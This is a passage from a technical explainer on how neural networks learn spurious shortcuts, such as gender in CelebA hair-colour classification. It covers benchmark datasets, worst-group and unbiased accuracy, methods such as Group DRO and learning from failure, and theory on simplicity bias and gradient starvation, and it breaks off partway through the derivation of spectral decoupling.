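# Training Methods That Keep Neural Networks from Relying on Shortcuts

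## What is a shortcut, and how do tests reveal one?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that gives the right answers on the training data by using something the task is not about. A standard example uses CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled for forty attributes. Researchers often train a neural network on 162,770 of these photographs to tell blond hair from any other colour. Only 1,387 of the training photographs, about 0.85%, show blond men. A network that used hair colour only for women and labelled every man "not blond" would get every blond man wrong, but would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on photographs with the same mix of people.

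Hair colour is the core feature, meaning the property that the task is about and that predicts the label wherever people use the model. Gender, which CelebA records as male or not male, is a spurious feature. It correlates with the label in the training data, but the task is not about it, and the correlation may weaken or reverse in another set of photographs. The rule "no man is blond" is a shortcut because it relies on gender.

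Two hair labels and two genders make four groups: blond men, non-blond men, blond women and non-blond women. Sorting images into these groups requires annotations for the spurious feature as well as the label, which researchers call group labels. CelebA has them, but most datasets do not, often because nobody yet knows which feature will mislead the network. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that work without group labels. Two examples are spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the network's outputs, and learning from failure, which trains a second network to expose the shortcut.

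Examples that the shortcut classifies correctly are bias-aligned, and examples that it misclassifies are bias-conflicting. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines both terms relative to a particular rule, so the choice of rule determines which examples count as bias-conflicting. If the rule for CelebA is "no man is blond", only the blond men conflict with it. If it is the cruder "men have dark hair, women have blond hair", the non-blond women, who make up more than two fifths of the dataset, conflict with it too.

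### What the network minimises

A classifier of this kind outputs one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a logit of 2 for "not blond" and 0 for "blond", the probabilities are 88% and 12%. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Here it is 0.13 if the person is not blond and 2.13 if the person is blond.

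With two classes a single logit $\hat{y}$ is enough, positive for one class and negative for the other. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, write the label as $y = +1$ or $-1$, and the loss on one example then becomes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y\hat{y}}\right)$$

The product $y\hat{y}$ is the margin, which measures how far the logit favours the correct class. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.007 at a margin of 5, and slightly more than 5 at a margin of −5. The loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

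Standard training minimises the average of this loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Every example counts once, so all the blond men in CelebA together carry 0.85% of the weight. A loss of 2 on each of them would add only 0.017 to the average.

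A test for shortcuts needs new examples, sorted by group, because a large network can classify almost all of its training images correctly in every group even when it relies on a shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CelebA. It classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including blond men. On new photographs, its accuracy was 94.8% on average but only 41.1% on its worst group. Presumably the network had memorised the training images of blond men and learned little from them about blond men in general.

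### Average, unbiased and worst-group accuracy

In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) ran such a test on ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, after standard training on the hair-colour task.

| Group | Share of training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | over 40% | 99.3% |
| Non-blond women | over 40% | 95.9% |
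| Blond women | about 14% | 83.3% |
| Blond men | about 0.85% | 42.8% |

Weighted by group size, these figures give the network an average accuracy of about 95%. For the same predictions, the network's unbiased accuracy, which counts every group equally, is 80.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 42.8%, below that of a coin toss.

Shrestha and colleagues also give a formula that slides between such measures. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $Acc_g$ the accuracy on it, then

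$$Acc(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\, Acc_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

$\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the unbiased accuracy. Negative values give more weight to the small groups. At $\alpha = -1$, the network in the table would score about 47%.

Average accuracy barely reflects the problem, since it would fall by less than half a percentage point if this network misclassified every blond man. Unbiased accuracy is better, but a gain in one group can offset a loss in another. On CelebA, spectral decoupling and Group DRO, a method that uses group labels, have nearly the same unbiased accuracy in the same comparison (88.6% and 88.5%), although the first classifies 73.3% of blond men correctly and the second 80.0%.

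Worst-group accuracy cannot be inflated in that way, but it is noisy. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% on CelebA with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, which corresponds to a test group of only about 180 blond men. Gaps of a few points between methods may therefore be noise, especially when each method was run only once, as in the CelebA comparison by Shrestha and colleagues. The measure also leaves out accuracy on the other groups, so a method can raise it by sacrificing accuracy on people the network used to classify well.

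Some papers report accuracy on the bias-conflicting examples alone, which can be mistaken for worst-group accuracy. Under the crude rule "men are dark, women are blond", the bias-conflicting examples are blond men and non-blond women. The ResNet-18 in the table averages 69.4% across these two groups, but its worst-group accuracy is 27 points lower. Published comparisons have confused the two measures. For example, Pezeshki and colleagues list 81.24% as the worst-group accuracy of learning from failure on CelebA, but Nam and colleagues had reported that number as accuracy on bias-conflicting examples.

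When there are too many groups to tabulate, researchers instead use tail accuracy, which is accuracy on rare cases. In GQA-OOD, a dataset of questions about images, the rare cases are questions whose answer is rare for that kind of question.

### Datasets with a built-in shortcut

The strength of the link between gender and hair in CelebA depends on which celebrities were photographed. Researchers build their own datasets when they want to control how strong such a link is.

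Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 belong to the rarest group, waterbirds on land. After standard training, a ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

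In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because a test set with the training mix would contain too few of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Overall accuracy on the balanced test set therefore differs from average accuracy on data like the training data, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data before they report an average. They also concede that a balanced validation set makes it easier to choose good settings than it would be in practice, where the validation data would normally be as skewed as the training data.

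Most of the other simple tests start from MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits, and add colour. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a task with two classes:

1. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random.
3. They coloured each image red or green, so that the colour agreed with the flipped label at a rate of 0.9 in one part of the training data and 0.8 in the other. In the test data the rate is 0.1.

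The random label flips limit any rule based on shape to 75% accuracy, so colour is the better predictor throughout training, but it fails badly in the test. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, far below guessing, while the same kind of network trained on grey images got 73.0% in the test. This set-up is harder than CelebA, where a network could judge everyone by their hair without losing training accuracy, because here a network has to give up training accuracy to do well in the test. The only evidence in the training data that colour is the unreliable feature is that it matches the label at a rate of 0.9 in one part and 0.8 in the other. A method that pools the two parts can't use that difference.

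Nam and colleagues kept all ten digits as classes in their Colored MNIST. They drew ten colours at random, paired each with a digit, and coloured the digits' strokes with slight random variation. Between 95% and 99.5% of the 60,000 training images are bias-aligned, meaning the digit has its paired colour, and the rest have one of the other nine colours. At 99.5%, about 300 images have a colour that doesn't match their digit. The test set contains every pairing of digit and colour equally often, so a network that relied on colour alone would score 10%.

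Their Corrupted CIFAR-10 follows the same plan, but uses small photographs of ten kinds of object and replaces colour with a type of image damage. One version pairs the objects with effects such as snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. The other uses various kinds of noise and blur, with undamaged images as the tenth type. The share of bias-aligned examples again ranges from 95% to 99.5%.

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, colour the background instead of the digits, which stay white. In training, each digit appears on its own background colour with a probability of 99% to 99.9%. They test once with the training mix and once with backgrounds assigned independently of the digit. Standard training scores 100% on the first test at every one of these probabilities, so that test does not reveal the shortcut.

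The table shows the unbiased accuracy of standard training on these ten-class datasets, as Nam and colleagues and Bahng and colleagues report it.

| Bias-aligned share in training | Colored MNIST (ten classes) | Corrupted CIFAR-10, weather and others | Corrupted CIFAR-10, noise and blur | Background-colour MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 45.2% | 41.3% | – |
| 98% | 62.3% | 30.2% | 28.3% | – |
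| 99% | 50.3% | 22.7% | 20.7% | 89.1% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 17.9% | 17.4% | 72.1% |
| 99.7% | – | – | – | 33.4% |
| 99.9% | – | – | – | 10.4% |

The shortcut doesn't cause all of each drop in accuracy. Nam and colleagues also trained the same networks on versions of the data in which colour or damage was unrelated to the label. These networks reached 96.4% accuracy on the digits but about 80% on the photographs. A score of 45% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 should therefore be compared with 80%, not 100%.

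### Why scores under the same name do not compare

At 99% bias-aligned examples, standard training gets 50.3% on one set of coloured digits and 89.1% on the other. Learning from failure reaches 74.0% on the first set, and comparing that figure with the 89.1% from the second would wrongly suggest that the method does worse than standard training. The two sets differ in where the colour goes and in whether it varies from image to image. Nam and colleagues also used a plain network of three small hidden layers, while Bahng and colleagues used a convolutional network, which is better suited to images. The published numbers aren't enough to determine how much each difference contributes.

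This mistake is easy to make because the datasets' names overlap. Bahng and colleagues call their background-colour set Biased MNIST, while the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it Colored MNIST. Shrestha and colleagues later gave the name Biased MNIST to a new dataset of their own, in which seven features are correlated with the digit. The name now fits that dataset better, and "background-colour MNIST" is a less ambiguous label for the older one. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) uses the name Colored MNIST for another task, telling even digits from odd ones.

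The number of classes also changes what a score means. In Arjovsky and colleagues' two-class dataset, guessing scores 50%, a rule that uses only colour scores 10% on the test data, and no shape-based rule can be expected to exceed 75%, so a score of 68% is close to the best possible. On Nam and colleagues' ten-class dataset, a score of 68% would leave room to improve by nearly 30 points.

Unbiased accuracy also depends on the number of classes and spurious feature values. With two of each, half of the groups are bias-aligned, so a network that relied only on the shortcut would still score 50%. With ten of each, only a tenth of the groups are bias-aligned, so the same network would score 10%. In the results of Nam and colleagues, a standard network trained on 99% bias-aligned data classifies all the bias-aligned test images correctly and 44.8% of the others. Its unbiased accuracy is therefore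 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.8% = 50.3%, which matches the figure in the table.

Baseline results vary even on CelebA, where everybody uses the same photographs. Shrestha and colleagues and Nam and colleagues both used standard training to teach ResNet-18 to classify hair colour, but the first group reports an unbiased accuracy of 80.3% and the second 70.3%. Nam and colleagues tested on the official validation images instead of the official test images, and the two groups chose their training settings differently. This ten-point gap between two runs of standard training is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this field report. Comparisons between methods are useful only when one team has run all of them on the same data, with the same network and the same effort at tuning.

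### What a method needs to know

The most useful way to sort the methods is by how much information about the groups they require.

Some need a group label for every training example. The simplest of these is reweighting: each example gets a weight in the loss inversely proportional to the size of its group, or, to much the same effect, the training procedure draws from all groups equally often. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, goes further. Sagawa and colleagues replace the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently fares worst:

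$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and updates it at every step. It draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights so that they sum to one, and then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses gain influence until their losses come down. Reweighting fixes the weights in advance by size, which is a poor guide when a small group is easy or a large one hard.

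On its own, though, Group DRO does little for a large network. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the method has almost nothing left to reduce. With ordinary settings on CelebA, it reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as standard training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with measures that keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, such as stopping training early or putting a very strong penalty on the size of the network's weights.

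On Waterbirds, they raised this penalty to ten thousand times its usual strength. Group DRO then reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, while standard training under the same penalty fell to 21.3%. When a network cannot fit every example, its worst-group accuracy depends heavily on which examples the loss lets it get wrong. Small groups also generalise worse than large ones, so the team added a correction of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

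In a wider search over settings, Group DRO scored 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.0% for reweighting. On MultiNLI, a language task in which words like "never" are correlated with the label "contradiction", Group DRO scored 77.7%. Reweighting scored 64.8%, slightly worse than standard training.

Group DRO uses group labels that other methods lack, so it serves as the reference for how much those labels can help. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) treats it as an upper bound on what a method without such labels can expect to achieve. That is a fair rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. On the ten-class Colored MNIST with 99% bias-aligned examples, Nam and colleagues measured 71.3% for Group DRO and 74.0% for learning from failure, which had no colour labels.

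Other methods train without group labels but need some to choose their settings, so a claim that a method works without group labels often applies only to the training set. Liu and colleagues train a network briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and give these extra weight in a second round. Neither round uses labels for gender or background, but the researchers chose the length of the first round and the size of the extra weight by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They found such labels essential for competing methods too. One of these, learning from failure, scored 78.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds when they tuned it this way, and 44.1% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

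A method that needed no information about the shortcut would have settings that work everywhere, or a way to choose them from ordinary data. Nam and colleagues came close with learning from failure, because they took its main setting unchanged from earlier work by others. Shrestha and colleagues object that the paper gives no details of how Nam's group selected its final models, and that the default setting is not always the best.

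The method of Bahng and colleagues instead requires a guess at the kind of shortcut. To fight reliance on texture, for example, they build a second network that can process only small patches of an image, then train the main network to differ from it.

How a method changes training is separate from what information it requires. A regulariser, in the strict sense, is a term added to the loss that favours some solutions over others, such as the familiar penalty on large weights. Spectral decoupling is one example. It adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^2$, which penalises large logits, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. It does not change how the examples are weighted in the loss.

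Learning from Failure has the same aim but adds no such term. It trains a biased network to follow the shortcut, so that its errors identify the bias-conflicting examples. The main network then learns from the same data with more weight on those examples. This is a form of reweighting that uses the biased network's errors in place of group labels.

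## Why do networks learn the easy feature first?

Nam and colleagues tested whether correlation alone is enough to produce a shortcut. They used a set of coloured digits in which 99% of the images had the colour paired with their digit, so each feature predicted the other about equally well. They trained a network to name the digit, then swapped the roles and trained it to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious feature. They repeated the test on the damaged photographs of Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table shows unbiased accuracy after training on the biased data and after training on data in which the two features were unrelated.

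| Task | Spurious feature | Biased training data | Unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Name the colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Name the object | Type of damage | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Name the type of damage | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, but it does serious harm in only one. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature misleads a network only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They call the correlation malignant in that case and benign otherwise.

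This argument is slightly circular, because the evidence that a feature is easier is that its correlation does harm. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) avoids the problem by varying the difficulty directly, using an artificial dataset whose class boundary can be made more or less complicated. A network of fixed size relied more on the spurious feature as the task became harder, while larger networks were more robust at any given difficulty. When the task was easy, even a strong dependence between the two features did not produce a shortcut.

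### Which examples the network fits first

The loss curves of Nam and colleagues show the same asymmetry. When colour is the spurious feature, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly drops to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images first rises and starts to fall only once the bias-aligned loss is near zero. When colour is the target instead and the other feature is spurious, the two curves are almost indistinguishable.

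The initial rise makes sense if the network learns colour first. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, so its loss is about 2.3 on every image. Suppose it then learns to assign 99% probability to the digit that goes with the image's colour and splits the last 1% evenly among the other nine. Its loss falls to 0.01 on a bias-aligned image but rises to 6.8 on a bias-conflicting one. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the few bias-conflicting images, so further training has to fit them, either by learning the shape of the digits or by memorising each image.

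Learning from failure depends on this order, since its biased network can expose the shortcut only if it learns the shortcut before anything else.

### What "simple" means

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simple rules. The 2020 experiments that established it used different definitions of "simple".

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if a boundary made of fewer linear pieces can separate the classes with the best possible accuracy. Each image in their best-known dataset has a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always shows a zero above a car, and the other a one above a truck. To test whether a network uses a given half, they replaced that half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which breaks its link to the label.

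Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy on the joined images. Randomising the vehicles did not change the networks' accuracy or even their logits, while randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the vehicles alone classified 95.4% of them correctly, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

A network that ignores the vehicles loses no accuracy here, since digit and vehicle never disagree. Shah and colleagues therefore built a second test in which the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. Each example had 50 numbers, one of which predicted the class 95% of the time with a single threshold. Each of the other 49 predicted it perfectly but needed a boundary of six pieces. Networks trained without the simple feature classified every test example correctly. Adding that feature to the training data lowered their accuracy to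 about 95%, and randomising it then reduced accuracy to 50%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how easily features could be read from a network before training. They passed images through an untrained network and tested how well a linear classifier could identify each feature from the network's internal activations. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. In some layers, the weaker feature was harder to read than it had been before training.

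They also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable hard one. The easy feature was linear, while the hard one required an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether two inputs differ and which no linear rule can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on the easy one.

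These tests are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such data because they had no general definition of a feature. Networks also need not ignore the harder half of the joined images entirely. Yunis (2026) returned to these images in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, using a method that trains networks in rounds and pushes later ones towards features that earlier ones missed. The middle layers of the later networks held much more information about the photographs. In a more practical image test, however, ensembles built this way did no better than ensembles of ordinary networks.

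Other researchers define simplicity by the order in which networks learn statistics, with class averages learned before correlations between pixels. Still others define it by frequency, with smooth patterns learned before fine detail. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training, raises the possibility that networks learn whatever patterns are most common, rather than favouring simple ones. In natural data, the most common patterns may also be simple. Colour in a coloured-digit dataset is easy by most of these definitions, so such datasets can't show which one is right.

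### How the shortcut holds back the core feature

A linear model with two inputs shows how ease and correlation combine. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the label $y$ and the spurious feature $a$ are each +1 or −1, and they agree in a share $r$ of the examples. The model receives the two numbers $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$, where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the core and the spurious feature. The shortcut wins if

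$$\beta_s(2r-1) > \beta_c$$

If both weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to the first push that gradient descent gives each weight. Every example pushes the core weight up. A share $r$ of the examples pushes the spurious weight up and the remaining $1-r$ pushes it down, so the net push is proportional to $2r-1$. With 95% bias-aligned examples, the spurious feature has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to get the larger push. A weaker spurious feature gets the smaller push even at a perfect correlation, which fits the result of the swap experiment.

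The shortcut also slows down whatever the network learns next. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, suppose that part of a network has already learned to use the spurious feature as well as possible, which means that it gives the class suggested by that feature a probability of $r$. With cross-entropy, an example pulls on the network in proportion to the probability still missing from its correct class. That is $1-r$ for each bias-aligned example and $r$ for each bias-conflicting one, so the average pull is

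$$r(1-r) + (1-r)r = 2r(1-r)$$

Without the spurious feature it would be one half. The gradient for the core feature therefore shrinks by a factor of $4r(1-r)$, which is 0.19 when 95% of the examples are bias-aligned and 0.04 when 99% are. (Pezeshki and colleagues' name for this kind of crowding out is gradient starvation, and spectral decoupling is their remedy.)

In simulations with an endless supply of new examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core feature, even at 99%. With limited data, the delay led to worse results. Their experiments also qualify Nam and colleagues' conclusion in two ways. A spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature still slowed learning considerably. And when both features had several levels of difficulty, networks learned them side by side instead of one after the other. In that case, methods that look for bias-conflicting examples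 among the early errors failed to pick them out. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks hide this weakness because the spurious features in them are much simpler than the core features.

### A proof for XOR

Qiu and colleagues had to assume that the network had already learned the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) covers the whole course of training. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training procedure. It adjusts the weights a little after each random batch of examples.

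Each input in the model is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so it is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither number alone predicts the label. The third number, $x_3$, equals the label in a share $r$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. A network with one hidden layer trains on new examples at every step, and both layers train at the same time.

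LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires small starting weights, large batches and an extreme correlation, in which the share of bias-conflicting examples shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. They evaluate the network after about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR if $x_3$ were absent. As $d$ grows, its accuracy at that point approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and zero on bias-conflicting ones.

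Training goes through these stages:

1. Within a few steps, the hidden neurons line up so that each one contributes to the output in the direction of $x_3$.
2. The weights on $x_3$ grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar rate, but $x_3$ has a head start that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.
3. The network classifies the bias-aligned examples with such large margins that they hardly produce any gradient, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

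This is a proof of priority and delay, and it doesn't rule out that the network learns XOR later. If the share of bias-conflicting examples stays fixed instead of shrinking, the weights on $x_3$ eventually stop growing and XOR can catch up. In a simulation with $d = 100$ and a large enough share, several neurons began to pick up XOR around step 500, while other neurons kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified version with a single neuron, in which XOR catches up at a rate of

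$$2r(1-r)\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

This is about 0.40 with 10% bias-conflicting examples and 0.09 with 1%. A full proof for this case is still missing.

### Simplicity as compression

The XOR result is about how long a network has to train. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how many different examples it needs. They treat learning as a search for the shortest message that would let someone who has the images reconstruct their labels. The message contains a rule and whatever corrections the rule requires. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, the part of its length that depends on the choice of rule is

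$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible prediction. To estimate $L(p)$, Marty and colleagues train networks on growing amounts of data and add up the excess loss until the network has mastered the rule. "Simple" therefore means learnable from few examples.

Suppose that a colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and a shape rule 2,000 bits. (These two figures are invented for illustration.) Shape always gives the right one of two labels, so the shape rule needs no corrections. Colour agrees with the label in 95% of the examples, which costs 0.286 bits per label. With 1,000 examples, the colour rule costs 50 + 286 = 336 bits in total and is far cheaper than the shape rule. With 10,000 examples it costs about 2,900 bits, and the shape rule is cheaper. The switch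 comes where the two costs are equal:

$$N = \frac{2000 - 50}{0.286} \approx 6{,}800$$

| Colour agrees with label | Extra bits per label | Examples needed before shape wins |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | 2,400 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 6,800 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 24,000 |

When the colour rule is right 99% of the time, the switch away from it takes ten times as much data as at 75%, although only about 240 of those examples contradict the rule. More data helps here because it includes more counterexamples. This may also explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept relying on a feature that was right 95% of the time. A dataset large enough to learn a hard rule on its own may still contain too few counterexamples to favour that rule over an easier one.

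Marty and colleagues tested the account on small coloured digits, training a simple network to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They varied how reliable and complex the features were, and compared the dataset size at which their formula predicted the trained network's main feature would change with the size at which it did. The two sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

More data can also make networks more likely to rely on a shortcut. In another of their set-ups, shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, and a column of pixels contained one of 100 random patterns that indicated how to interpret the colour. A network that memorised these patterns could predict the training labels better than shape allowed, but its rule would fail on data with new patterns. The networks relied on shape at medium dataset sizes but switched to the patterns when they had more data.

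The formula assumes that each rule uses only one feature, whereas real networks shift gradually and mix features. Its predictions also come from toy images and small networks, because estimating $L(p)$ requires training from scratch many times. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks have already partly learned complex features, so they should need less data to switch to the core feature.

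### When the simple feature is the right one

Simplicity bias helped in the colour-naming half of the swap experiment. The network learned colour, ignored the digit and was right almost every time. The bias can also help larger models. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted its strength in CLIP, a family of image models that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from unfamiliar sources, while those with a weaker bias were more robust to images an attacker had altered to fool them.

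A method that always steers a network away from the easy feature will therefore do damage on some tasks. Whether it can tell these tasks apart from the training data is a question that Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, answer with a counterexample. They describe two ways of producing coloured digits with two classes:

- **Shape is the core feature.** This is the two-class dataset of Arjovsky and colleagues, with 25% of the labels flipped and a colour that matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
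- **Colour is the core feature.** The label follows the colour, with 15% of the labels flipped. The shape then matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other.

Once the halves are mixed, the two datasets have exactly the same statistics. In both, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, and each of the four combinations of right and wrong is as common in one set as in the other. No amount of such data could show which feature will still work elsewhere. Lin and colleagues prove that any data of this general kind has a similar counterpart with identical statistics.

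They also ran several methods on both versions, with test data in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is core | Test accuracy when colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, told which half each image is from | 66.4% | 84.7% |
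| Training on the core feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses a standard network's errors to guess how to split the data. It performs very well if shape is the core feature and very badly if colour is. The "learning from failure" method scores about seven points higher than standard training in one version and six points lower in the other. Only the method with extra information does well in both.

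A method that uses only inputs and labels can't remove shortcuts without an assumption about which features are spurious. Learning from Failure assumes that they are the ones a network learns first. That assumption about the task is reasonable for backgrounds and colours, but the training data can't confirm it.

Splitting the data by source replaces this assumption with evidence if the sources differ enough. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show that if the spurious features behave alike in every source, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the core feature. In one of the settings they analyse, halving the difference between the sources quadruples the number of examples needed, so a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones. They also construct cases where the data is enough to identify the core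 feature but, under a standard kind of hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can find it.

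## How does spectral decoupling work?

With two classes and a margin of $m$, the probability still missing from an example's correct class, which determines how hard the example pulls on the network, is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to an image's margin has size 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. Suppose a network is learning to classify coloured digits. It learns colour first, and colour alone gives an image a margin of 6. The gradient for that image is then only 0.5% of its size at a margin of 0. The digit's shape would also identify it, but the network gets almost no signal from this image to learn shape.

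Pezeshki and colleagues call this gradient starvation, a term from a 2018 paper that Pezeshki co-wrote. In 2020 they defined it precisely, proved that it occurs in a simple case, and derived spectral decoupling as a remedy.

### Features as directions

The proof needs a network that is simple enough to analyse, so Pezeshki and colleagues assume that its layers are extremely wide. The weights of such a network barely move during training, and each logit is then nearly a linear function of them (researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime):

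$$\hat{y} = \Phi\theta$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the vector of logits for the $n$ training examples and $\theta$ is the vector of weights, both measured from their starting values. Each entry of the matrix $\Phi$ is the effect of one weight on one logit.

Multiplying each row of $\Phi$ by the example's label, +1 or −1, turns effects on logits into effects on margins. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, then splits the result into three factors:

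$$Y\Phi = USV^\top$$

- The columns of $V$ are directions in which the weights can move. These directions are the "features" of the theory.
- The diagonal matrix $S$ contains the strength $s_j$ of each feature, which is the overall effect on the margins of moving the weights one unit in that direction.
- The entry $u_{ij}$ of $U$ is the weight of feature $j$ in example $i$.

A feature here is any direction the decomposition produces. It may mix colour and shape, and it may not match anything a person would name.

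The network's response to the features is

$$z = U^\top Y\hat{y} = SV^\top\theta$$

and the margin of example $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j u_{ij}z_j$. Let $z_j^*$ be the response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

In words, the network ends up using feature $j$ less when feature $i$ gets stronger, although feature $j$ itself has not changed.

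### Where the coupling comes from

Pezeshki and colleagues start from cross-entropy with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

This is hard to minimise directly, so they rewrite the loss on each example as a maximum:

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[H(\alpha) - \alpha m\right]$$

where $H(\alpha) = -\alpha\log\alpha - (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$ is the entropy. The $\alpha$ that achieves the maximum is the missing probability from the start of this section. There is one such number per example, and together they are the problem's dual variables.

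For given values of $\alpha$, the best weights have a simple formula, in which each example contributes in proportion to its missing probability:

$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}(Y\Phi)^\top\alpha$$

Substituting these weights leaves a problem in $\alpha$ alone. Gradient ascent on that problem, with learning rate $\eta$, follows the equation

$$\dot{\alpha} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}US^2U^\top\alpha\right)$$

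The first term is the margin that corresponds to each missing probability, and the second is the margin that the weights produce. The two are equal at the optimum.

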